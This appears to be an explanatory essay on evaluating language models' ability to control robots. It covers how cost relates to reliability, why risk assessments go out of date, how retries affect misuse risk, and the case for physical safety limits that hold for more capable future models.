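On the hardest real-robot tasks in Playground's projection, the top language model succeeds 10% of the time, and each completed task costs about $115 and takes about 30 minutes. This implies about $11.50 and three minutes per attempt. At a 90% success rate, a completed task would cost about $13 even if computing became no cheaper. A forecaster who treats high cost and low reliability as separate obstacles could therefore be counting low reliability twice.

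### What developers should do about it

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking specific indicators because existing forecasting methods are limited. Developers of general models should include robot control among these indicators, even if they don't make robots or train models for them. A risk assessment that assumed a language model couldn't have physical abilities would have been wrong about Astra.

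Assessments also go out of date. If a ninefold jump happens in one quarter out of eight on average, the chance that at least one has happened since an assessment is 12.5% after three months, 23% after six months and 41% after a year. These figures depend on the assumed rate, but they show why a fixed annual review is a poor fit for this risk. It makes more sense to repeat the tests with each major model, and again when someone finds a much better way to connect an existing model to a robot.

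METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only when success exceeds 98%, so a model that succeeds half the time may have little commercial value. A much lower success rate can be enough for misuse. If an attacker can easily retry and the attempts are independent, a 10% success rate gives an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, though. METR found that GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of tasks near its time horizon, and retrying those wouldn't have helped. Developers should therefore report how success varies between tasks as well as the average.

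A developer can't rely on a model's poor control to keep a robot safe, because control may improve faster than the safeguards. Limits on force, speed and movement need to work for a much more capable model than the one being tested. Publishing test results even when scores are close to zero, as Anthropic did in July, would also help outsiders.
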